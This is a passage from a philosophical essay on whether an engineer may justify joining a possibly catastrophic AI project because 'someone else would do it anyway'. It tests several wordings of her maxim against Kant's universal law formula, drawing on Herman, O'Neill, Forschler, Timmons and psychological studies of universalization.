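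Herman offers another route in an earlier chapter of her book, which she had published as an article in 1985, according to her UCLA CV (2016). Kahn notes that she bases general duties there on the value of rational nature, roughly people's capacity to reason and set their own ends. A catastrophe that killed people would destroy that capacity, so there is a presumption against risking one for pay.

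The presumption needs some limit, because everyone who drives to work puts other people at risk for his own convenience. It presumably covers only serious risks, and someone has to judge which those are. The engineer does not have to make that judgment, because a catastrophe is serious on any view.

Suppose the engineer tries to rebut the presumption by saying that someone else would sign. Kahn quotes Herman's condition that a maxim can rebut a presumption "only if its justificatory basis is something other than self-interest". Under Wording 2 (replaceable), her reason for signing is the pay and the work. The fact that someone else would sign doesn't give her another reason to sign, so it can't rebut the presumption.

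The claim that "someone else would do it anyway" might instead show that the presumption doesn't apply to the engineer. A man accused of stealing bread can say that his child was starving, which is a justification, or that the bread was his, which denies that he stole anything. The engineer's claim is more like the second reply. She is denying that she endangers anyone, because the danger would be about the same without her.

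Her denial succeeds only if "endangering people" means making a catastrophe more likely and doesn't also include helping to build something that may cause one. The rules of moral salience would have to settle which description is right. Parents rarely accept "my brother would have eaten it anyway" from a child who took a biscuit, which suggests that ordinary moral training favours the stricter description. But that training deals mostly with minor wrongs, so it may not settle a case like hers.

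An engineer who acts on Wording 3 (safer hands) has a better case. Her reason is to lower the risk to other people, which is at least the right sort of reason. But it must also be strong enough to justify years of work on the system, and it hardly is if she would make the system only trivially safer than the next candidate would.

### What the engineer has to test

Herman's two chapters differ about what the engineer should do next. In the chapter on generic maxims, the universal law test establishes the presumption, and people decide on exceptions by considering the value of rational nature. In the earlier chapter it is the other way round. Kahn points out that Herman does not explain the change.

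The engineer asks a different question on each model. On the later chapter's model, she asks whether taking the job for her reason is compatible with the value of the people it puts at risk. On the earlier model, she asks whether she could will that everyone who faces this presumption rebut it in the same way. The earlier model seems more useful for examining replaceability, because every other applicant can offer the same excuse, which would not be true of a purely personal one.

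Kahn's most serious objection to generic maxims, for the engineer, is that it isn't clear how general a maxim must be to count as generic. Herman thinks deceitful promising fails the test but paternalistic deceitful promising, which is meant to benefit the person deceived, passes. There would then be a presumption against deceitful promises in general but apparently none against the paternalistic kind. Kahn compares this to speed limits. Driving at 40 miles per hour in a 25 zone is generally illegal, but generally legal for an ambulance heading to an emergency with its siren on.

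The engineer could claim that her case is like the ambulance driver's. She would say that dangerous work someone else would do anyway is its own type of act, to which no presumption applies. She would then be narrowing the type instead of the maxim. Herman could reply that she has again added a circumstance without a justification. That seems right, but "on the way to an emergency" is also a circumstance, and it plainly matters. To explain the difference, Herman would have to say which circumstances can change an act's moral type.

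Kahn also objects that the account depends too much on motives. People can be wrong about what morality requires, so he finds it implausible that acting for moral reasons can always rebut a presumption. An engineer might sincerely believe that she has a duty to bring about powerful AI as soon as possible, whatever the risk. But the condition Kahn quotes uses "only if", which makes an unselfish reason necessary without making it sufficient. Herman can therefore say that the engineer has offered the right sort of reason and still failed to rebut the presumption. Herman would then need to explain when such a reason is strong enough.

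### How much is left for the categorical imperative?

O'Neill doubts that Herman's account gives the universal law test a large enough role. She thinks Herman is torn between two views. On one, the rules of moral salience only prepare people to use the categorical imperative. On the other, they are an independent basis for moral judgement, which threatens to make the categorical imperative redundant. Schumski has the same worry about any account of moral sensibility.

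Herman's claim that the rules of moral salience create no duties is meant to keep them from settling the verdict before the maxim is tested. O'Neill compares the rules to an early warning system, and a warning can alert an agent to a danger without determining what she should do. An engineer who has noticed the danger in a job doesn't yet know whether she would be justified in taking it because she would do it more safely than someone else.

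One of O'Neill's own examples shows that the division is less clean than this suggests. She says that someone who has noticed bullying must still decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner (2022) replies in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* that judging something to be bullying rather than teasing already suggests that intervening is the right response. Similarly, an engineer who has learned to describe the job as "endangering the public for money" has nearly decided to refuse it, while one who has learned to call it "working on a product with known risks" has nearly decided to accept. So the rules can do much to decide the verdict, even if their official role is only to draw attention to a question.

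Herman's 2006 paper *Reasoning to Obligation* suggests a better way to divide the roles of moral knowledge and the categorical imperative. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, willing is reasoning that moves from evaluative premises to an intention by a principle of inference. An argument needs rules of inference even when its premises are good. Likewise, the engineer's moral training could supply the premise that a catastrophe counts against the job, while the categorical imperative determines what she may conclude from it.

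This is a good reply to the charge of redundancy, but it makes O'Neill's other question more pressing. She asks what shows that the rules of moral salience pick out the morally relevant descriptions. A valid argument from bad premises would not help the engineer. Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, agrees that virtuous people must have internalised certain patterns of awareness, but argues that this has far-reaching consequences that Kantians had not recognised.

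Herman looks for a foundation in what Kant calls the fact of reason, our awareness that the moral law binds us. As Vaccarino Bremner explains her view, this awareness makes us conscious of ourselves as moral agents and directs our attention to the conditions of human agency. If this argument works, it gives a reason to put the danger on the list and leave off the colour of the office, because a catastrophe, unlike the colour of the office, would destroy people's agency.

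Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant's text doesn't support this use of the fact of reason. In the passage Herman relies on, Kant moves directly to the formula of universal law and calls it the fundamental law of pure practical reason. If the moral law is the formula, it can't be a separate foundation for rules that people need before they use the formula. O'Neill also thinks these passages concern the status of practical reason, not judgement. Neither objection shows that human agency is the wrong thing to attend to, but without the fact of reason, Herman has to defend its value in some other way, and the universal law test then looks less like the starting point.

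### Herman's later books

Her later work moves in that direction, though not at once. A review of her 2007 book *Moral Literacy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she still gave the formula of universal law priority over Kant's other formulas in deliberation. By 2021, in *The Moral Habitat*, she denied that there is any "categorical imperative procedure", as Ameriks (2022) points out in a review of the book.

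Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, quotes a still sharper passage in which Herman complains that attempts to generate duties from Kant's texts have been ad hoc and have relied on the results people wanted. This criticism seems to apply to Herman's own derivation from generic maxims.

A moral habitat is an environment that free and equal people make by living together, and it includes their laws as well as their personal duties. Each duty serves a value, and to follow a duty well, people have to know what it is for. Ameriks gives the example of truth-telling, where the default rule against lying serves the value of rational communication and allows exceptions that serve the same value. This is how Herman deals with the murderer at the door who asks where his victim is.

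The structure is much like that of a presumption and its rebuttal, but the presumption no longer comes from a failed generic maxim. The 2021 view is closer to the 1985 article, which also began with the value of rational nature. Herman now says that Kant's arguments supply moral categories, which order moral life as his categories of the understanding order experience. Vaccarino Bremner finds the comparison illuminating but isn't sure that it avoids the need to derive duties. The categories of the understanding need rules for applying them, and one could read particular duties as such rules, derived from the categorical imperative.

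Herman kept Kant's formulas. Her next book, *Kantian Commitments* (2022), collects essays that rethink his moral framework. According to the publisher's description at Schweitzer, she holds that the formulas frame moral reasoning with standards of validity and soundness, which fits the 2006 paper. But the engineer can no longer expect her to recommend testing the four wordings with a procedure. To that extent, she came to agree with O'Neill that the procedure had little remaining use, although she drew a different lesson from this.

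The later account also requires people to know more in advance. In *The Moral Habitat*, another review of the book, Allais (2024) quotes Herman's claim that accurate moral deliberation depends on "prior knowledge of what we are free to do". A baker knows from property law that the flour is hers to use. If the law doesn't settle who may expose everyone else to a catastrophe, the engineer lacks the corresponding knowledge about her work, and a good upbringing can't supply it.

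### When the danger has become ordinary

The rules of moral salience depend on culture and education, and a workplace can re-educate people. In her first month at the company, the engineer may be shocked to hear colleagues discussing the odds of a catastrophe over lunch. After two years she may joke about it. She still knows about the danger and could defend her own estimate of the odds, but she no longer feels that the danger calls for a justification.

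*Moral Literacy*, Metapsychology's review of Herman's 2007 book, explains that moral literacy includes emotional and motivational dispositions as well as a grasp of concepts. The engineer may lose those dispositions long before she loses the concepts, so she can include the danger in her maxim and still lack what Herman thinks she needs.

O'Neill warns that resting moral judgement entirely on the rules of moral salience risks relativism. If what matters morally were only what a group had learned to notice, a company that had stopped worrying about a catastrophe would not be making a mistake.

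Herman's appeal to the conditions of agency gives her a standard for criticising what a group has learned, so she is not a relativist. If the people at a company no longer see a threat to everyone's life as something they must justify, their training is defective, even if they all agree. In *The Moral Habitat* she recognises that societies can create fear and racial anxiety, which inhibit people's moral capacity. Ameriks explains that Herman distinguishes this capacity from what someone is able to do at a given moment, and that she thinks every human being has it. So the engineer who jokes about the danger could still come to see it properly.

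But a capacity is not much use to someone who has no occasion to exercise it. Allais argues that, on Kant's account, people living under unjust conditions can't fully make sense of their obligations and are very prone to moralising self-deception. A company is only part of a society, and the engineer goes home every evening to people with other habits. But she still has a strong motive to share her colleagues' view of the work, since she spends most of her day with them and they are probably her friends.

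In her most recent account of duty, *Duty and Deontology*, Herman (2024) rejects the idea that making the right choice settles the matter. Her example is a good dentist, who keeps asking whether the treatment hurts even though the patient agreed to it at the start. The questions may not reduce the pain, but they give the patient a say in what happens. This suggests that the engineer hasn't settled her duty to the people at risk when she signs. She has to consider again what that duty is for when the company gives her a new task.

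Herman adds that respect requires people to talk, where possible, with those their actions affect, as well as to act in ways they could justify to them. MacAskill argued that the people climate change harms most would want Sophie to take the petrochemical job, but nobody in his example asks them. The engineer can't consult everyone a catastrophe might kill, but she can describe her work to a few people outside the industry, tell them that someone else would do it anyway, and listen to what they say.

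## What happens when everyone acts on "someone else would do it anyway"?

The next candidate for the job may fear the system as the engineer does, and be willing to join only because he expects that she or somebody else will. She is probably thinking of a keen rival when she says that someone else would take the job. But under the universal law test she has to imagine that everyone in her position reasons as she does, so she has to consider candidates like him.

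### Fifty candidates for one post

In an invented example, a company has one post to fill on a dangerous project, and exactly 50 people can do the work. It will offer them the post one at a time until somebody accepts, and will abandon the project if all 50 refuse. All 50 have the same policy of accepting if and only if at least one of the other 49 would accept.

It may look as though any number of them could be willing, but most numbers contradict the policy:

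- If exactly one person is willing, she has no willing replacement, so her own policy requires her to refuse.
- If between 2 and 49 people are willing, everyone who is unwilling has a willing replacement, so the policy requires her to accept.
- If all 50 are willing, each has 49 willing replacements, and everyone is following the policy.
- If nobody is willing, nobody has a willing replacement, and again everyone is following the policy.

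So either all 50 are willing or none of them is. The candidates could have the same skills, fears and debts in both cases, and differ only in what they expect of each other. Whether they all expect the others to accept or all expect them to refuse, they are right. Each candidate therefore helps to make "someone else would do it" true or false for the other 49, rather than simply discovering it as a fact about the job market.

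The pattern in which everyone refuses is much easier to upset than the one in which everyone is willing. Suppose one of the 50 thinks the system is safe and would take the job no matter what the others did. The other 49 then each have a willing replacement, so they become willing too. One person who would refuse no matter what doesn't make the others refuse, because the remaining 49 can still count on each other as replacements. Even if 48 people refused on principle, the last two could each be willing because the other was.

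Without "only if", each candidate's policy is to accept if at least one of the others would. The same two patterns are possible, but the policy never requires a candidate to refuse, even when she has no willing replacement. If she accepts because she needs the money, the policy requires the other 49 to be willing too. All 50 might still refuse, but only for a reason that isn't in the policy, such as a long commute. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, describes people as following a conditional maxim "vacuously" when its conditions are not met.

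Wording 2 (replaceable) is an "if" policy. The maxim with the clause "unless my joining would make a catastrophe likelier" is closer to the stricter "if and only if" policy.

### A maxim that confirms itself

If Wording 2 were a law, everyone who was qualified, feared the system and expected someone else to take the job if she refused would help build it. As more people did so, each of them would have more possible replacements and better grounds for her belief. By contrast, a law of false promising would destroy the trust that the borrower needs.

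The engineer would also still get what she wants. The company might pay her less, because it wouldn't need to pay extra to attract candidates with scruples, but she would still be paid. So even on Korsgaard's practical reading, Wording 2 doesn't seem to contain a contradiction in conception. If it fails, it must be because nobody could rationally will it as a law.

There is a good argument that nobody could will this maxim as a universal law. Once people expected each other to join, no single refusal could stop a project the engineer fears. The law would also cover every other dangerous project, including those she has no part in and earns nothing from. A catastrophe would end her agency along with everyone else's.

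Millgram sets out a similar Kantian argument against violence. If everyone killed whenever it served their interests, anyone's plans could end suddenly, and no agent can coherently will that. He notes that the argument depends on human fragility, so it wouldn't apply to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who crawls out from under a boulder only slightly crumpled. People who may have to survive a catastrophe are fragile in the way the argument requires.

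Hughes's workshop draft *Kantian Ethics in Competitive Contexts* extends this kind of argument to carelessness. Everyone's safety depends on other people driving carefully and dealing with hazards on their property, so nobody can rationally endorse total indifference to other people's safety. The engineer could answer that she isn't indifferent but believes her refusal would protect nobody.

That answer leads to the best-known defence of Wording 2. If the engineer is already replaceable, making her maxim a law seems to change nothing. If the other 49 candidates are willing today, there would be 50 willing candidates under the law, but still one post and one dangerous system. It is hard to see why she couldn't will a world almost exactly like her own.

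But a maxim can fail the test even if making it a law wouldn't make the engineer's world worse. Suppose Kant's man who refuses to help others lives in a town where nobody helps anybody. Making his maxim a law would change nothing there, but he still couldn't will it, because he may need help one day. Similarly, the engineer would have to will that the other 49 be ready to build the system, but their readiness is what she regrets when she says that someone else would do it.

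Her better reply is that the law covers only people whom someone else would replace, so she can will it while hoping that nobody is ever replaceable. In the same way, someone can will that everyone with a broken leg see a doctor without willing any broken legs. But unlike seeing a doctor, which doesn't break anyone else's leg, each person's acting on Wording 2 makes others replaceable and so brings them under the law.

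This reply works better for the stricter policy. Everyone who follows the policy will refuse as long as nobody else is willing, so if a person wills it as a law, it remains possible that the system never exists. But a single enthusiast removes that possibility, and there is likely to be one wherever people disagree about the danger.

Wording 2 applies only to people who fear the system, so enthusiasts will take the job anyway. That may support the engineer's excuse when there is a single post, but a large project needs many people. Suppose the company needs 40 engineers and 200 people are qualified, of whom 30 see no danger and 170 do. If everyone is willing, the company can replace any one of the 170. If all 170 refuse, it can fill only 30 of its 40 posts. Each of the 170 can therefore be right that someone else would take the job if they alone refused, even though the company couldn't replace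 them all.

### How much danger, and for what?

The case against Wording 2 depends on the danger being serious, but "may cause catastrophe" covers a chance of one in a million as well as one in three. The engineer therefore needs to put her own estimate of that chance into the maxim.

A universal law also covers many projects. If each has a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 projects is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each has a one in a million chance, the chance of at least one is about 0.01 per cent. An engineer who accepts a one in a hundred risk for her own project may be unable to will that everyone take such risks whenever someone else would take their place.

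A higher salary doesn't help her to will the law, because it wouldn't protect her from everyone else's projects. A benefit to people's ability to live and pursue their ends could help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she has a 5 per cent chance of dying early from diseases that the system would cure if it didn't cause a catastrophe. If the chance of a deadly catastrophe is 1 per cent, the system lowers her combined risk of early death from disease or catastrophe to 1 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, it doubles her risk. Even this comparison understates the harm of a catastrophe, which, unlike her death from disease, may leave no one else alive to carry on.

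| Believed risk | Little benefit beyond pay and interesting work | Large benefit to people's lives and agency |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, even over many projects | Wording 2 probably passes | Wording 2 passes |
| Serious | Wording 2 fails in will | Unclear |

Many people in AI would say they are in the unclear case. Kant's formula gives no way to weigh risks against benefits. On Millgram's account, the imagined world has to put enough obstacles in the way of the ends that agents might reasonably adopt, but he doesn't say how many are enough. Forschler proposes using probabilities. He argues that if it is irrational to will that one's ends become impossible, it is proportionately irrational to will that they become less likely. This would give the engineer something to estimate, though Forschler accepts that it may turn Kantian ethics into a kind of consequentialism.

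### Two people who each think they are safer

Wording 3 (safer hands) has a different problem. Suppose two candidates, Ben and Carla, each believe the other is less careful. Both can accept the post on Wording 3, but they can't both be right. If all 50 candidates believed they were the most careful, at least 49 would be wrong.

If people judged each other accurately, Wording 3 would work well as a law. Ben would accept the post if his replacement were less careful than him. If the next in line were Carla, and she were more careful, the maxim would give him no reason to accept, and he could step aside. The post would tend to go to careful people, which is the maxim's purpose.

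If everyone overestimated themselves, anyone offered the post would accept it, so it would go to the company's first choice. Making Wording 3 a universal law would then not lower the risk. It might not raise it either, because the post has only one holder and someone would have taken it anyway.

Two companies can do more damage by reasoning this way. Suppose each builds a system because it thinks the other is less careful, and each then hurries to stay ahead. If the hurry adds more risk than the extra care removes, the maxim defeats its own purpose when everyone acts on it. On the practical reading, this is a contradiction in conception, as in the false promise. The reasoning that Coxon attributed to his former colleagues at Anthropic concerns companies, so it is open to this objection unless one company really is more careful and its presence lowers the risk.

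A defender of Wording 3 could say that the people in Kant's imagined world reason as they should, which was also Millgram's preferred answer to the problem of the gullible lenders. Ben and Carla would compare their evidence, and at least one would change their mind. On that assumption, Wording 3 passes. But the actual engineer may be as biased as her rivals, and she can't count her own confidence as evidence when they are equally confident. She needs a reason that would persuade someone who knew both candidates. Without one, she can't tell whether she is in the circumstances her maxim describes.

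### Tennis at ten on Sunday

The engineer's excuse depends on other people being ready to do the same, whereas some innocent plans depend on other people doing something different. Herman discusses a person who plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings, when the courts are free because other people are in church. Sensen traces the example to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. If everyone came at ten, nobody could play, so the maxim seems to fail for the same reason as the night shift.

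Sensen adds the example of someone who pays her credit card bill on time. Card companies depend partly on the interest from people who pay late. If everyone paid on time, there might be no credit cards, yet nobody thinks she ought to pay late.

The tennis player could add a condition, such as "if a court is free". *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* defends such repairs, arguing that suitable conditions do not let wrong maxims through in other cases. According to Forschler, Herman rejects the strategy because it seems to work equally well for free riders, who enjoy something that other people pay for. A fare dodger could decide to travel without a ticket as long as enough other people buy one. If this were a law, the dodgers would start paying whenever the railway ran short of money, and the trains would keep running.

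"Someone else would do it" is also a condition about other people, so the engineer needs to know whether she is more like the tennis player or the fare dodger. Wieland, who defends a Kantian account of what makes free riding unfair, looks at whether people take each other's preferences into account. Tennis players care whether others would rather play now or later and adjust their plans, while free riders act the same way whatever others prefer.

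By this standard, the engineer looks more like the fare dodger. Suppose all 50 candidates would prefer that nobody built the system, and each is willing to build it only because the others are. Under Wording 2, she responds to what the others would do and ignores what they would prefer. If the others all wanted it built, she could say she was respecting their wishes, but the people outside the company whom a catastrophe might kill have preferences too.

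Forschler separates the two kinds of maxim by their effects. Agents in general become more likely to achieve their ends when people take up a limited advantage with little or no loss to others, as the tennis player does, and less likely when people free-ride. Each extra engineer who is willing to join makes a dangerous project easier to staff, so this standard also counts against Wording 2 if the project does more harm than good. It seems the better of the two standards for judging her, because it would still apply if every candidate and bystander knew too little to have a preference.

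Competing for the job isn't the problem. Hughes argues that nobody can rationally value beating other people for its own sake, since not everyone can come out ahead. But everyone can try to win, and they can all succeed in trying, whoever wins. So people can compete for desirable jobs if they value something that isn't competitive, such as there being plenty of useful work. The engineer can will that 49 other people apply for the post she wants.

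Hughes is stricter about copying a competitor's wrongdoing. If a retailer cheats its staff of overtime pay, a rival that has to keep its prices down is not allowed to cheat its own staff too. But a rancher whose neighbour grazes cattle on her land is allowed to graze hers on his, because the person she harms is the one who wronged her. An AI company that takes risks because its rivals do is more like the rival retailer, since most of the people it endangers are not competing with it.

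### Maxims that work only if everyone joins in

Forschler's main objection is that the universal law test checks a maxim under the wrong conditions. The engineer wants to know whether she may act in her actual circumstances. To apply the test, she has to consider whether she could will to act in the same circumstances, except that everyone else will act on her maxim if she does. Forschler compares this to asking what would be rational for someone with a magical power over other people.

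Some bad maxims pass only because of this addition. One is to always drive on the left in order to arrive safely. If everyone did this, everyone would be safe, but someone who drives on the left in France may kill people. Another is to refrain from all violence in order to promote peace. This would work if everyone did it, but may lead to disaster if one violent person doesn't. A third is to give only an equal share of the help people need, divided among everyone who could give it. If ten people could each give $10 towards a $100 operation and nine of them give nothing, the tenth still gives only $10 and the patient goes untreated.

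A Kantian could reply that the driver in France is making an ordinary mistake about how to arrive safely, and doesn't need a moral test to find it. That seems right, and the same reply may work for the pacifist if his purpose is peace. It is less convincing for the person who gives her exact share, because if her purpose is to do no less than her part, she achieves it even though the patient dies.

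Others might tell the driver to replace his maxim with one of following the local custom. Forschler answers that the test can force people to revise only maxims that fail it, and the driver's original maxim passes.

His objection matters most for a maxim outside the four wordings: "When a company offers me a post building a system that I believe may cause catastrophe, I will refuse, in order to prevent the catastrophe." This maxim passes very easily, because there would be no system if everyone refused. But if the next candidate would accept and is reckless, a lone refusal may make a catastrophe more likely. So if an engineer finds that Wording 2 fails, they can't conclude that refusing is best just because the maxim of refusing passes. The objection also applies to Wording 3, because it passes more easily in a world where people judge themselves accurately than in the real one.

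Wording 2 is different because it looks harmless when one person acts on it and alarming when everyone does, so imagining full compliance doesn't help it. Forschler thinks a maxim that fails Kant's test will also fail the stricter one he prefers, which is whether someone could will that any possible agent act on the maxim in any situation. This isn't obvious if we judge people one at a time, because each of the 50 candidates can truly say that her own acceptance makes no difference, given the other 49. He would have to judge the effects of any number of people acting on the maxim, as he does with free riders.

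### How people answer "What if everyone did that?"

Psychologists have tested whether people reason in this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm follows, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John, one of the holidaymakers, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

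In one version of the story, nobody else is interested in the hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's action has the same harmless result in both. But among about 600 participants, 76 per cent found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44 per cent did when the others also wanted to use the hook.

The participants might have inferred from the 19 refusals that the community disapproved of the hook. To check this, Levine and colleagues ran another experiment with 250 people, in which the others always refused out of attachment to traditional fishing. John's action was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when widespread use of the hook would have destroyed the fish, compared with 93 per cent when it would have done no harm.

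Levine and colleagues think that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, rather than if everyone did it. This avoids the conclusion that it is wrong to be a dentist, since most people who feel free to become dentists don't want to. They put the idea into a formula for the probability that someone will find an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

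Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things go if they all do, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. τ measures how strongly a person responds to the difference between U(n) and U(0), and β measures how far she leans towards or against accepting when the two are equal. In the 40-post project, if only 12 qualified people would ever want such work, n is 12, and the project would be short of staff even if they all felt free to take it. If n is 170, the company could fill every post.

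Only some participants reasoned this way. When 350 people judged the story with six different numbers of interested holidaymakers, 55 per cent always found John's action acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would begin to suffer. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker tendency when they heard about a boy who wanted a stone from a path. Of the 180 who heard two versions, 143 gave the same answer to both.

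*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes a later study by Awad and colleagues about jumping the queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Among the questions about consequences, the one about always allowing that kind of queue-jumping had the strongest negative correlation with finding it acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the fishing experiments, because people who already disapprove of an act may exaggerate what would happen if everyone did it.

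People also don't seem to be asking quite the question that Korsgaard finds in Kant, which is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. His profits would be safe even then, so universal use wouldn't defeat his purpose. But the share of participants who found his action acceptable fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen also wanted to use the oil. The participants seem to have cared about what would happen to everyone on the lake.

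These results record people's judgments, so they can't show that using the hook is wrong. They also don't directly test the engineer's excuse. John can say that his act is harmless because nobody else will use the hook, while she says that hers is harmless because somebody else would take the job. Levine and colleagues excluded participants who didn't accept that the others would leave the hook alone, so nobody in the main experiments judged a version of John who expected the fish to die whatever he did. Some people who condemn John for exploiting other people's restraint might excuse the engineer because she isn't exploiting any.

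Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the principle to universalize. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. Their participants seem to have ignored his name without anyone telling them to.

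## Can something other than the maxim fix the relevant features?

People who judge John's fishing seem to know that his name doesn't matter, but nothing in the universal law formula explains why. Timmons thinks Kant's formula of humanity can explain this. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. "Humanity" here means roughly the capacity to reason and to set ends for oneself.

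Timmons treats the universal law formula as a decision procedure, a method for working out what to do, and the formula of humanity as a criterion of what makes acts right or wrong. The two can differ even within one person's ethics. For example, a utilitarian might think that acts are right when they produce the most happiness overall, but have good evidence that people produce more of it by looking after their own happiness. She would then decide what to do by considering her own happiness, although that isn't what makes her acts right.

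If acts are right or wrong because of how they affect humanity, the relevant facts are the ones that bear on humanity, and a maxim should mention all of those and no others. Timmons finds many of these facts in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, which derives particular duties from this idea. "Lying", "servility" and "malice" are short names for descriptions that always matter morally when true of an act. Other facts matter only in some cases, as a person's age may matter to how much he should economise on food but not to most other decisions.

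Kant's list of duties doesn't include one about helping to build a dangerous system, but the engineer can derive it. A catastrophe would kill people who reason and set ends, so the danger belongs in her maxim whether or not she cares about it. Her name and the month are irrelevant to anybody's humanity, so she must leave them out. Timmons points out that this also removes false positives, because people may add only relevant details to a maxim.

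Replaceability seems to belong in the maxim too, because it is a fact about how her act affects humanity. If someone else would do the same work, her joining hardly changes what happens to anyone. So on Timmons's account, she should probably test something close to Wording 2 (replaceable).

### Does the universal law test still add anything?

In easy cases, the universal law formula doesn't seem necessary. A borrower who knows that a false promise manipulates the lender, and that manipulating people fails to respect their humanity, already knows that the promise is wrong. Timmons accepts that people can often reach the right conclusion without the formula, but he thinks it is still useful because people like to make exceptions for themselves, and imagining a maxim as a law makes them step back from their own wishes.

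Timmons also thinks the universal law test helps when an act has relevant features both for and against it. Suppose a murderer asks a woman where his intended victim is. If she misled him, she would be lying and also saving a life. Both features bear on humanity, so her maxim has to mention both. The test then helps her find out whether such a lie is compatible with treating people as ends. Timmons presumes that it is.

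The engineer is in a similar position. The danger counts against signing, and replaceability is supposed to remove the objection. The formula of humanity puts both into her maxim but doesn't settle which prevails. When she imagines Wording 2 as a law, she sees that the people who act on it make each other replaceable. She would probably have missed this by looking only at her own effect on others. The test seems to help her more than it helps in Timmons's example, since most people know what to say to the murderer without it.

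But this creates a difficulty for Timmons. He holds that the universal law test is completely reliable if people apply it correctly to a maxim with all the relevant features, and he admits he has only sketched the connection between the two formulas. Suppose Wording 2 fails the test even though the engineer's joining changes nothing for anyone. If only effects on humanity matter, the test has rejected a harmless act. Timmons could reply that she still fails to respect the people at risk. That may be right, but then respect doesn't depend only on effects, and he would have to say what else it depends on.

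The philosopher M. G. Singer had already called the formula of humanity "absolutely useless", because people can't tell whether they are treating someone merely as a means until they have decided that the treatment is wrong. His objection seems too harsh about the danger, since we can see that death ends a person's capacity to reason without first deciding whether the engineer acts wrongly. It is stronger when applied to her own part, because it is about as hard to decide whether she would be using the people at risk merely as a means, when others would put them at risk anyway, as to decide whether she may sign.

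Timmons also considers the charge of circularity, since he puts moral content into the maxim before testing it. He answers that the test was never meant for morally neutral descriptions, and that Kant's own examples already have moral content. He agrees with the philosopher R. M. Hare that calling a feature relevant usually presupposes a moral principle. His answer describes Kant's examples fairly, but it concedes much of what Anscombe said, because the universal law formula does need a stipulation about relevance, even if Timmons can supply it from elsewhere in Kant.

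The formula of humanity may be necessary for another reason. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that if the universal law test, in its two versions, were the only standard, no maxim would be obligatory. Someone could universalize both a maxim of always using hand sanitizer after petting dogs and a maxim of never using it, but she can't have a duty to adopt both. Passing the test therefore makes a maxim only permissible, and an engineer whose maxim of refusing passes has learned only that she may refuse. The paper exempts Timmons from this argument because he relies on the formula of humanity as well.

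### When is a principle universal?

Timmons first identifies the relevant features and then applies the universal law test to them. Schumski doubts that any solution with this structure can work, since whatever identifies the relevant features threatens to make the formula superfluous. She proposes to dissolve the problem by rejecting the standard assumption that a principle is universal if and only if it covers every action of the type it mentions.

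On this assumption, "take any available job you are qualified for" is universal only if it holds for every such job. This helps explain why the wording matters so much. If a principle covers a type of action that includes both baking and contract killing, both get the same verdict. Someone therefore has to sort actions into the right types before the test can begin.

Schumski instead treats the universal law formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. On this reading, people can notice what matters by applying the test, so they don't need a separate capacity for noticing it beforehand. The engineer might begin by thinking that the job is interesting and well paid, and ask whether she could will that everyone decide as she is about to. In trying to answer, she imagines living among people who take such jobs, and notices the danger for the first time. Applying the test would then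 lead her to reword her maxim, so she wouldn't need to reword it first.

This probably describes how many people actually think, and it fits Kant's confidence that ordinary people can work out their duty without philosophy. But if a universal principle needn't hold for every instance of an action type, it must be universal in some other sense that lets us distinguish a real exception from an excuse. "Someone else would do it anyway" could be either. The graduate who has never heard of the danger is also a problem, because he could sincerely ask whether everyone might take well-paid work they enjoy and imagine only that many people would be content.

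### The egoist who pays his debts

Parfit thought Kantians should give up the concept of a maxim altogether, and claimed they would not be "losing anything worth keeping". *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) examines his main argument and defends a version of Kant's view against it.

Parfit imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever would be best for himself. He steals when he can get away with it, but he also pays his debts and puts on warm clothes. Parfit calls this policy a mixed maxim because people can follow it in both right and wrong acts. Nobody could rationally will that everyone be an egoist, so Kant's formula seems to imply that the man acts wrongly even when he puts on warm clothes. An engineer who always takes the highest offer also has a mixed maxim, since it might lead her to test brakes one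 year and build a dangerous system the next.

A common reply, which Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm have made, is that the formula judges maxims, not acts. On this view, the egoist's policy is wrong, but paying his debts isn't. Parfit anticipated this reply by distinguishing what the egoist does from "his doing of it", and argued that neither is wrong when the egoist puts on warm clothes.

Hoesch and Sticker disagree, using a case in which the egoist takes medicine for a cold. He would take it even if he were told that another person would die without it. Nobody tells him this, but he was still ready to let a person die for the sake of his cold. Parfit also describes a man who risks his life to save a child from a river because he hopes for a reward. Hoesch and Sticker point out that on the same maxim he would have thrown a child in for a reward. They want him to keep seeking rewards, since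 he might otherwise leave the child to drown, but only where he violates nobody's rights.

Herman made a related reply to Parfit. She imagines a reformed gangster who feels remorse for his crimes, but also for the person he was and for what he could easily have done. Similarly, an engineer might be ashamed, years later, that she would have signed whatever the odds, even if the system turned out to be safe.

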